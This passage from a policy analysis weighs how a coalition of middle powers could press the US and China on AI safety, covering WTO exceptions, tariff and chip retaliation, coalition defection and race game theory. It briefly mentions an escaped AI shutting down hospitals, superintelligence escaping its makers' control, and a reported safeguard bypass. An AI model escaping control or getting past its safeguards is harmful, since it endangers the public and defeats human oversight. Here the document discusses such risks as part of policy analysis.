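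The leading case on such exceptions concerned sea turtles. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to fit their nets with devices that let turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In 1998 its appeals court, the Appellate Body, accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim, but ruled against the United States because it had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own and had negotiated seriously with only some exporters. The American government then agreed to accept other programmes that were equally effective, and offered talks to the countries it had neglected. It kept the ban, and the Appellate Body upheld it in 2001.

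To win such a case, an AI coalition should offer talks to Washington and Beijing before imposing a ban. It should also accept an American or Chinese safety test that is as good as its own, much as the ozone treaty let members trade with outsiders who followed its limits.

Governments can also invoke national security. The agreement on goods lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". For decades it was unclear whether a panel could review such a claim. Ukraine brought the first case to resolve the question, after Russia restricted goods crossing its territory from Ukraine to Central Asia. In 2019 the panel decided that it could judge whether an emergency existed, and described one as armed conflict, a serious crisis or something similar. A government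 has more freedom to choose its response, but it must act in good faith and the response must be plausibly connected to the emergency. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine plainly were such an emergency.

Dangerous research by a friendly country probably would not count as such an emergency. An escaped AI that had shut down hospitals might qualify, but by then the coalition would be too late to prevent the accident. Export controls on chips would be easier to defend under another clause, which covers goods that supply armed forces.

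The American government could not easily object to a broad reading of the security exception in trade rules, because it insists that each country alone judges its own security. It used that argument to defend its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. In 2022 WTO panels rejected the defence in cases brought by China, Switzerland, Norway and Türkiye. Norway and Türkiye later signed the Call for Control, and they would have to explain their change of position if they now used the American argument.

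The United States appealed those rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal and leave the case undecided indefinitely, which keeps the winner from getting the WTO's permission to retaliate. A coalition member could do the same if the United States won a case against that member's AI rules.

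This would not work as well against China. China belongs to an alternative appeals system with the EU, Japan, Canada, Norway, Singapore and others, whose members have agreed to accept its rulings in disputes with one another. Trade law would therefore restrain much of the coalition more in its dealings with China than with the United States. But the United States threatened supporters of the shipping charge without waiting for a trade ruling, and it probably would not wait for one over AI.

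## How could Washington and Beijing hit back, and would a coalition hold?

The United States and China can each hurt a single middle power more than that country can hurt them, and both have recently used trade to change smaller states' policies. European governments resisted American tariff threats over Greenland in January 2026 by responding together. But that dispute lasted five days, and an AI coalition would have to stay united for years while both powers offered its members separate deals.

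### American tariffs, chips and protection

The United States could use two trade laws to impose tariffs on a coalition's members. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that the Commerce Department considers a threat to national security. Trump used it in 2025 to raise tariffs on steel and aluminium to 50% and to put a 25% tariff on cars, including those from allies. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 covers foreign policies that unfairly burden American business. It is a closer fit for a dispute over AI rules because Washington has already used it against rules for technology companies. In 2019 American officials found that a French tax on digital services discriminated against companies such as Google. They later announced a 25% tariff on $1.3 billion of French goods but suspended it before it took effect, and France kept its tax.

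These laws have mattered more since February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs does not authorise tariffs. Sections 232 and 301 require an investigation before the president can impose tariffs, which would usually give a coalition months of warning. But the investigations into steel and cars are already complete, so he could raise those tariffs quickly.

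Washington can also retaliate against particular companies and people. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies if the EU continued to enforce its digital rules, and named the French AI developer Mistral as a possible target. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had overseen those rules, from entering the United States.

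Export licences determine which countries can buy large numbers of advanced American chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let 18 allies buy freely but capped sales to most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and Singapore. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. But the need for licences has changed how foreign companies behave. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, said it had sold its Chinese investments and was replacing Huawei equipment while it wanted American chips and an investment from Microsoft.

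American protection is the hardest thing for many allies to replace. In March 2025 Trump paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine after a public argument with President Volodymyr Zelensky. About a week later Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal, and Washington restored both. Few coalition members would be as desperate as Ukraine, but Estonia, Latvia, Japan and South Korea all plan their defence around American help.

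Brookings thinks Washington might threaten chip licences, cloud services, security ties and semiconductor trade even if middle powers only wanted to build more of their own AI capacity. A coalition that imposed sanctions on the United States should expect harsher retaliation.

### Two models go offline

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received the American order that barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had heard of a bypass technique, presumably for the models' safeguards.

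The US government had not ordered a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Americans lost access as well, but only because Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign.

The order showed that Washington can cut off foreign customers within hours, though it was not a punishment for anything a foreign government had done. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Companies that build such checks could exclude foreigners under a future order and keep serving Americans. They could block a whole country even more easily, and OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve users in China.

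A threat to cut off access to American AI would work best against a coalition with modest aims. A government that wants tested American models in its hospitals has a lot to lose if Washington withdraws them. Members of the sanctions coalition that Conjecture and ControlAI propose would already be restricting imports of American AI services, so a cut-off would hurt them less.

### Pax Silica and the draft letter

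Washington also has its own AI coalition, Pax Silica. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supplies AI depends on, from minerals to finished models. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, signatories say they will cooperate to protect sensitive technology and will try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration is not binding and does not forbid signatories from joining other groups.

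Pax Silica has 25 signatories according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, or 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) includes eight of the 20 countries that signed the Call for Control (Australia, Finland, Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates), as well as the EU, Japan, South Korea and India. Most of the governments a sanctions coalition would need have therefore already promised to work with Washington on AI supplies.

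On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling 35 governments to choose sides (carried in the Jerusalem Post, *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*). These governments had signed an American statement on AI cooperation in June. The draft said that signing Pax Silica was a commitment and could not be combined with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision (Outlook India, *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*).

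The draft's immediate target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had launched in July. But the draft did not name China, and Brookings warns that its wording could also cover middle-power projects unrelated to Beijing. A coalition that withheld chips from the United States would clearly conflict with Pax Silica. Washington would find it harder to object to a shared safety test on those grounds. It is not publicly known to have penalised the eight members that signed the Call for Control.

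The department had reportedly not sent the letter when bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* appeared on 18 August, and no later public report shows that it did. Kazakhstan was the only known member of both groups, and RUSI's article in October still listed it in both. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reported that, four days after the leak, Kazakh and Chinese scientists agreed to build an AI platform together. An aide to Uzbekistan's president said the country, which belongs to WAICO, wanted both advanced American technology and cheaper Chinese models.

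A member expelled from Pax Silica might not lose much yet. Bean found few tangible results in the group's first months. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not determine how much of a planned $250 million fund Congress had approved or the State Department had spent. Access to future chips and models probably attracts members more than the fund does.

In November, ten members, including Japan, South Korea, India, Britain and the United States, signed another declaration in San Francisco. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which supports joint efforts against "economic coercion" and supply chain disruptions. The signatories probably had China in mind. But if Japan withheld photoresist or South Korea withheld memory chips to force a change in American policy, Washington could accuse them of the conduct they had agreed to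 oppose.

### How China singles out a country

China often punishes one country at a time by restricting imports of a few of its products. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent international inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, much as a country might call for an outside investigation of an AI accident. China then imposed tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley and up to 218% on Australian wine, and blocked or delayed shipments of coal, beef and lobster. Australia did not give way. Its farmers and mines found other buyers for much of their barley and coal, although its winemakers suffered, and China removed the last major barriers at the end of 2024. American and Canadian mines sold more coal to China during the dispute, so Australia's allies profited from its punishment. This suggests that members of a coalition may not share the losses when China punishes one of them.

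In 2021, Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its name, rather than "Taipei" as China would have insisted. Chinese customs stopped clearing Lithuanian goods. China bought only about 1% of Lithuania's exports, so it also pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. German manufacturers with factories in Lithuania risked losing Chinese customers over Lithuania's decision.

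China can also reward governments for working with it. In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of WAICO, which will be based in Shanghai. Beijing says the organisation will promote cooperation and global governance of AI. Xi Jinping used the launch to promote Chinese models that anyone can download, which appeal to countries that cannot afford American ones. An AI coalition would have to recruit some of these countries, particularly if it needed to include a fifth of the world's population.

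China has criticised Washington for building exclusive groups. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the November signatories an "exclusive small circle". That criticism would make it awkward for Beijing to demand that WAICO's members leave other groups, though Beijing would probably object strongly to sanctions. Reuters reported that China was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models. Such limits would give Beijing leverage similar to that of the American order of June, but would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

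### The Nexperia dispute

In 2025 the Dutch government tried to control one Chinese-owned company, and the resulting dispute disrupted car factories around the world. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on an American trade blacklist. On 30 September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to gain the power to block Nexperia's decisions. He said serious mismanagement threatened to move essential knowledge and production out of Europe. In early October a court in Amsterdam suspended the company's Chinese chief executive.

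The United States had extended its export controls to companies like Nexperia a day before Karremans acted. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that the company would probably need a new chief executive to avoid those controls. Karremans denied acting under American pressure.

On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan. The company sent about 70% of its European-made chips to China for packaging, so carmakers soon ran short. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico, and European manufacturers warned that they might have to do the same. After Trump and Xi met on 30 October, the White House announced that shipments would resume. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, but the chief executive was not reinstated, and the Dutch and Chinese parts of the company kept fighting over supplies and payments.

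China's response hurt companies in Germany, Japan and elsewhere that had no say in the Dutch decision but could press the Dutch government to back down. The packaging of cheap car chips has nothing to do with advanced AI, so a coalition that prepares only for restrictions on AI chips and models could miss the ones that would hurt its members most. The Netherlands was not at the meeting between Trump and Xi that helped restart the shipments, even though its own order had started the dispute.

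### Canada drops a tax

Canada planned to tax large technology companies 3% of their revenue from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. Three days before the deadline, Trump broke off trade talks over the tax and promised new tariffs within a week. Mark Carney's government announced on 29 June that it would drop the tax, and the talks restarted. Trump still raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35% on 1 August. He broke off talks again in October over a television advertisement by the province of Ontario.

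The earlier rule for when a government yields to sanctions also explains Canada's retreat. Canada's parliamentary budget officer had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or roughly US$1 billion a year. Canada sold the United States more than US$400 billion of goods in 2024. If Canadian exporters had borne the whole cost of a 1% tariff on those goods, they would have lost about four times the tax's expected annual revenue. Yielding was reasonable if it brought lasting relief, but Canada got only another month of talks.

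Seven months after dropping the tax, Carney appealed at Davos for middle powers to act together. Experts discussed Canada's position at a private meeting in Ottawa in June 2026. One policy adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The adviser wanted a coalition to provide the bargaining power Canada lacked. But Carney had reportedly agreed that week that the United States could lead an AI coalition.

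### Europe refuses over Greenland

On 17 January 2026 Trump announced a 10% tariff on goods from Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Britain. It would start on 1 February, rise to 25% in June and last until the United States had a deal to buy Greenland from Denmark. Five of the eight countries later signed the Call for Control. Jonas Gahr Støre and Alexander Stubb, who launched the call, sent Trump a joint message asking him to calm the dispute.

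The eight governments issued a joint statement rejecting the threat. EU officials prepared to restore the tariffs they had suspended the previous summer on €93 billion of American goods, and the European Parliament halted work on a trade deal with Washington. On 21 January Trump met Mark Rutte, the head of NATO, in Davos. He then announced the outline of an agreement on Arctic security and dropped the tariffs he had threatened.

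European unity was probably one of several reasons for Trump's retreat. American share prices had fallen by about 2% the day before, and some Republican senators opposed the plan. Rutte also gave Trump something he could present as a success. The EU never imposed its tariffs, so it is hard to say how much the threat mattered.

Trump also asked far more of Denmark than of Canada. Canada could drop its tax in a weekend, but no Danish government could have agreed to sell Greenland against Greenlanders' wishes. Like Canada, the EU gave way when the American demand was more bearable, accepting a 15% tariff on most of its exports in July 2025 without retaliating. The Greenland dispute is therefore only a partial answer to Anton Leicht's doubt that the EU would stand up for its AI rules. If Washington offered to lift a costly tariff in return for a softer test, some member governments would want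 to accept.

### What can the Anti-Coercion Instrument do?

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that took effect in December 2023, applies when another country uses or threatens trade or investment restrictions to make the EU or a member state change a policy. American tariffs meant to stop the Commission from enforcing the AI Act would fit that definition well.

The procedure has several steps:

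1. The Commission investigates, normally for no more than four months.
2. The member governments decide whether the conduct is coercion. They normally have eight weeks, or ten at most.
3. The Commission asks the other country to stop and tries to negotiate.
4. If that fails, the Commission can impose countermeasures under the supervision of the member states.

The decision in the second step needs a qualified majority, which means at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Hungary alone could block EU sanctions but not this decision. Four governments representing more than 35% of the population could block it.

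The EU's possible countermeasures include tariffs, limits on trade in services, exclusion from public contracts and weaker protection for intellectual property. It could therefore respond to a tariff on German cars by restricting American cloud or AI companies. That would hurt firms with influence in Washington, but also the many European companies that rely on their services.

The EU had never used the instrument before the Greenland dispute. Emmanuel Macron called for its use then, but Trump withdrew the tariffs before the EU had started the procedure. The procedure's first two steps alone could take about six months, far longer than Canada held out. The instrument also protects only the EU and its members. The EU can coordinate with other countries under threat, but Norway, Canada and Singapore would have to retaliate under their own laws.

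### Why would a member leave?

Suppose ten countries form a coalition whose success is worth $100 billion to each of them. If all ten stay, the coalition has a 50% chance of success, and American retaliation costs each member $20 billion. Each member therefore expects a net gain of $30 billion.

Washington then offers one member a private exemption from the retaliation. If that member leaves, the other nine still have a 40% chance of success, and it would benefit from safer AI as much as they would. It can expect $40 billion from leaving and $30 billion from staying, so it leaves. If each departure lowers the chance of success by ten points, the same offer would tempt every other member. Once everyone has accepted, the coalition is gone and nobody gains anything.

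A member stays only if

*d* × *B* + *P* > *R* + *E*

where *d* is how much its departure would lower the coalition's chance of success, *B* is what success is worth to it, and *P* is the penalty for leaving. *R* is the retaliation it would escape, and *E* is any extra reward for leaving.

In the table, Washington also offers the member access to chips worth $5 billion.

| Situation | Expected result of staying | Expected result of leaving | Choice |
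|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $30 billion | $45 billion | Leaves |
| Washington aims all $200 billion of retaliation at this member | −$150 billion | $45 billion | Leaves |
| The ten members share that $200 billion equally | $30 billion | $45 billion | Leaves |
| Leaving brings a $20 billion penalty | $30 billion | $25 billion | Stays |
| No penalty, but success is worth $300 billion to this member | $130 billion | $125 billion | Stays |

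### Testing the remedies

Sharing losses would keep Washington from ruining one member to frighten the others. In the example, sharing cuts the target's loss from $200 billion to $20 billion, but the target would still do better by leaving. The members would also have to raise the money. When China blocked Lithuania's exports, the Lithuanian government set aside €130 million to support its companies, and Taiwan offered a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in credit. Larger economies would need far more. Germany sold about €160 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so replacing a tenth of those sales would cost the other members €16 billion a year, and no fund could replace American intelligence or troops.

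Imposing penalties at the same time, as Conjecture and ControlAI propose, would help at first, and Europe's joint response over Greenland suggests it could make threats more credible. But a member could still accept a private deal days later.

Penalizing members that leave would address the problem more directly. In the example, any penalty above $15 billion would be enough. But the remaining members would have to impose it on a former partner, and would lose trade themselves while already suffering American retaliation. Heavy penalties would also discourage governments from joining. Reserving benefits for members would be easier. These could include a safety test that opens all their markets, or early access to chips if Taiwan and South Korea took part. A country that left would lose these benefits without any new decision to punish it.

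The first version of the proposal did not deal with separate deals between Washington and individual members, an omission since acknowledged. The suggested remedy is very heavy penalties for leaving, but the proposal treats how seriously leaders take the danger as the most important factor. A government that expected superintelligence to end its country's independence, even if everything else went well, would be hard to buy off. The last row of the table supports this, because a member that values success three times as highly stays without any penalty. But leaders can lose elections, and a coalition built on one prime minister's fears might not survive a successor who cares more about car exports.

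The inequality also gives some members a strong reason to stay. If the coalition would collapse without a particular country, that country would get $30 billion by staying and only the $5 billion of chips by leaving. Washington would have to offer it more than $30 billion to leave, but would need to persuade only that one country.

India could be that country, since a coalition would struggle to reach the population threshold without it. Washington has singled India out for pressure before. In August 2025 Trump doubled the tariff on many Indian goods to 50% because India was buying Russian oil. The following February he cut it to 18% and said that India had agreed to stop buying the oil, which the Indian government did not publicly confirm. India joined Pax Silica the same month.

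## Does US-China rivalry defeat pressure from outside?

Rivalry makes outside pressure harder to use well. A penalty that falls mainly on one power can give the other the lead, and each will endure a great deal to prevent that. A large enough penalty on both can leave both better off. In late 2026 the two governments were discussing AI accidents, but neither had agreed to slow down.

### A two-player example

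The earlier rule for when a government yields to pressure applies to a single target. With two rivals, what each loses by complying also depends on what the other does.

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing to build more powerful AI and holding back. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 3. If both race, each gets 2, because the race is expensive and dangerous. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

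Each power does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, a power scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it scores 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Both therefore race and score 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Without a penalty, holding back is only 1 point worse than racing, whether or not the other power races. If outside governments impose a penalty of more than 1 point on any power that races, holding back becomes the better choice for both.

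| Reward for racing alone | Penalty | United States | China | Benefit to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | Races | Races | 2 and 2 |
| 4 | 2 on any racer | Holds back | Holds back | 3 and 3 |
| 4 | 2 on the United States only | Holds back | Races | 1 and 4 |
| 10 | 2 on any racer | One races, the other holds back | | 8 and 1 |
| 10 | 8 on any racer | Holds back | Holds back | 3 and 3 |

American officials would fear the outcome in the third row. The penalty stops the United States from racing, but China then races alone and takes the lead.

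If racing alone is worth 10 points, a power gives up 7 by holding back alongside its rival, so the penalty must exceed 7 to deter racing. A smaller penalty can make matters worse. With a penalty of 2, neither power wants to race if its rival is racing, but each would race if its rival held back, so one of them probably will.

A coalition could also penalise a power only when it races while the other holds back. With the original rewards, a penalty of 2 would cut the reward for racing alone from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 each power gets when both hold back. Each power would then hold back if it trusted the other to do so. The coalition would never have to punish the world's two largest economies at once, but it would need to create that trust.

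### Equal rules, unequal pressure

A coalition could write the same rule for both powers and still put much more pressure on one of them. The EU bought about €518 billion of goods from China in 2024 and €333 billion from the United States, according to Eurostat. If exporters bore the whole cost of a 3% tariff, Chinese firms would lose about €15.5 billion a year and American firms about €10 billion. Relative to the size of each economy, the Chinese loss would be more than twice as large as the American loss.

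Limits on AI services or chips would hurt the United States more than China, because American companies sell far more AI in Europe and depend more on foreign chips. A coalition could even out the burdens by combining a goods tariff with limits on AI services, but each power would still complain about the measure that hurt it more.

Members also depend on the two powers to different degrees. The table gives rounded shares of goods exports from official statistics for 2024. The tariffs of 2025 and 2026 have since changed these flows, so the figures are only a rough guide.

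| Exporter | Share going to the United States | Share going to China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 76% | 4% |
| EU (exports outside the EU) | 21% | 8% |
| Japan | 20% | 18% |
| South Korea | 19% | 19% |
| Australia | 5% | 35% |

Canada would find it much easier to punish China than to punish the United States, while the reverse is true for Australia. If each member enforced the rule only where it felt safe, the pressure on each power would depend on which countries had joined. The current signatories of the Call for Control include many American allies, which would find it easier to act against China. But the AI measures they could take most easily would affect American companies.

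### Would either power gain by racing alone?

The example assumes that a power wants to race alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it should not want to. They accept two assumptions made by advocates of racing: superintelligence (ASI) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive. A rival that expected ASI to give such an advantage would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat another superpower's armed forces could also destroy its maker if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to overthrow their own government.

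If Katzke and Futerman are right, a power would do worse by racing alone than if both held back. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each power prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it fears that the other will. In their illustration, each power gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their text implies that a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0, although the printed table appears to swap these two figures.

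With these numbers, a power should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. That threshold is very low, but it depends heavily on the value of 0 assigned to holding back when the rival doesn't. A state that puts survival first might assign −50 to that outcome because it would be at its rival's mercy. It would then need to be about 86% sure that its rival would hold back.

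Roussel and colleagues used a model to find that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, and they calculated how much the danger has to matter for that to be true. In the model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% risk of a catastrophe for both states, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes that risk. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from losing control of ASI, measured on the same scale.

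Let *W* be the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, *s* the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and *q* the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. Let *σ* stand for technological uncertainty, and let *B* = (1 − *s*) / *σ*. A state does best to pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *W* (1 − e^(−*B*)) *q* / (1 − *s*) − 1

and to pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *s* *W* (e^*B* − 1) *q* / (1 − *s*) − 1.

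The table applies these formulas to two equally matched powers.

| Conditions | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner takes all, less uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the second row, both powers race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. They both pause if they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, either outcome is stable, and which one they get depends on trust.

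A penalty for racing lowers these thresholds. If *C* is 1 and the other conditions match the second row, a penalty worth about 7% of a safe win is enough to keep two pausing powers from racing. Making each power pause whatever its rival did would take a penalty of about 22%. A safe win means supremacy over the other superpower, so even 7% of its value may be more than any coalition could take away.

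In the model, a power that is far ahead may pause while the one behind races, because the trailing power has little chance of winning otherwise. This would happen if the leader had a 90% chance of winning and *C* were 2. The United States currently leads, so China might need more persuading. That is unwelcome for outside governments, which have less influence over Chinese AI than over American AI.

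Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real states choose repeatedly, hold different beliefs about the danger and have politicians who must win elections. Their pause is also milder than a ban, because both states still develop ASI eventually and one of them still wins. They assume the pause makes the result completely safe, but a real pause would probably remove only some of the risk.

### How reliable would the checks have to be?

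In a trust dilemma, imperfect checks can be enough, because neither power wants to cheat as long as it thinks the other is complying. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States cared only about its own survival, it would build ASI. But if inspections cut the chance of China building it to 5%, holding back would be safer.

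They doubt that promises or other commitments could change a state's calculation when its survival is at stake. The same reasoning applies to sanctions. If they are right, outside governments would achieve more by helping each power see what the other is doing than by threatening either power's exports.

To verify that a state is keeping an agreement, inspectors may have to see things that would help its enemies. Katzke and Futerman argue that this problem is manageable for ASI because developing it would require huge data centres that are visible to satellites and separate from ordinary civilian AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips could supply the rest of the evidence.

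The claim about separate data centres looks weaker now than it did in 2024. The companies most likely to build ASI are developing it as the next version of products that businesses already use, and they can move chips between research and serving customers. Inspectors looking for dangerous work would also see many commercial secrets.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are more doubtful about verification in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They question whether states could check compliance with an agreement or would accept the monitoring required. They also expect better algorithms to let developers build ASI on widely available hardware in the long run, which would make inspections of large data centres ineffective. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could honestly disagree about who was ahead.

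The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they cover different periods. Satellites and auditors might support an agreement for several years, even if not forever. But a coalition that used up its leverage to get such an agreement would need a plan for what to do after it ended.

Rendall and colleagues see more promise in joint research on keeping AI under control, which does not require inspections. No state benefits if its rival loses control of ASI, so each has a reason to share solutions. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Outside governments could start by inviting Chinese experts to existing meetings on AI safety.

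### Is time running out?

A coalition's leverage probably shrinks as a leading power approaches an advantage it considers decisive. The reward for racing alone rises, and in the two-player example the penalty needed to deter it rises from 1 to 7. The power will also have had longer to replace foreign suppliers, and slow-acting sanctions may take effect too late.

The model by Roussel and colleagues supports part of this argument. In the second row of the last table, the powers are more certain about the technology than in the first, and they must fear catastrophe much more before they will pause. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain if progress makes ASI look more certain. Rendall and colleagues add that a power might even risk war if it saw its rival's AI begin to improve itself very quickly.

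But accidents can make governments more willing to act. The attack on Hugging Face helped produce the Call for Control. Another incident may have affected the superpowers directly. According to Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a Chinese article retelling a CNN story, an AI chatbot wrongly told American military analysts last spring that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the report. CNN published the story on 18 September, and officials from both countries discussed AI in New York two days later.

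Huxiu infers a connection from these dates, but neither government has confirmed one. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it did not know about the incident. The talks were part of a longer series on trade, so they might well have covered AI anyway.

A disaster caused by one country's model could also make the other race harder. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reported that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Outside governments can influence such reactions a little by investigating incidents quickly and publishing what went wrong, whichever country's model was involved.

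Waiting for a disaster is a bad strategy, because the first one large enough to change minds might be too large to recover from. If outside governments prepare a draft agreement in advance, they could propose it in the weeks after a smaller accident, when leaders are paying attention.

### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At their summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another dialogue in November. But Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

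Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. This agreement goes further than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

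Trump's remarks on AI regulation that week seemed to conflict. He told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. He may see no contradiction, since he objects to rules made by international bodies and was describing a deal between two presidents. That position allows for some American restraint, but it gives outside governments very little say.

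China says it wants international rules. Xi has promoted a global AI organisation since 2025, and in Shenzhen he called on both countries to keep AI under human control. China gives up less by taking these positions than the United States would, because limits on frontier AI would first bind the United States, which leads. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to win a race to superintelligence, and they attribute much of the talk of a race to American companies and officials. Roussel and colleagues mention some evidence against this view: Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. American leaders believe the race is real, and that belief matters most for American policy.

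The talks have not stopped the competition over chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, including through data centres abroad. This weakens the leverage of countries such as Malaysia, which might have set safety terms for Chinese companies renting computing power there. On 1 December China's commerce ministry objected to the new restrictions and to American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027.

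The US and China scheduled another AI dialogue for 27 November, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No public account of its results is known. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead made such talks easier, but that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

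The United States and China have begun to discuss incident reporting and testing, the same modest steps that the Call for Control demands, without being forced to. Their rivalry has not prevented these talks. But the incident channel is bilateral, so if an American AI agent damaged a hospital in Oslo, Norway might hear nothing through it.

### Allies inside the American industry

Some of the people building frontier AI want it to slow down. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking worldwide cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Altman promised OpenAI would do the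 same and that Musk endorsed the essay. Two months earlier, Musk had helped to stop a voluntary testing scheme.

Support extends beyond chief executives. More than a thousand employees had already asked Washington to prepare the tools for pacing AI development. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humans controlling a system a thousand times more capable than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reported.

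Trump has chosen a much weaker approach. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press explained in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), and does not require anyone to slow down.

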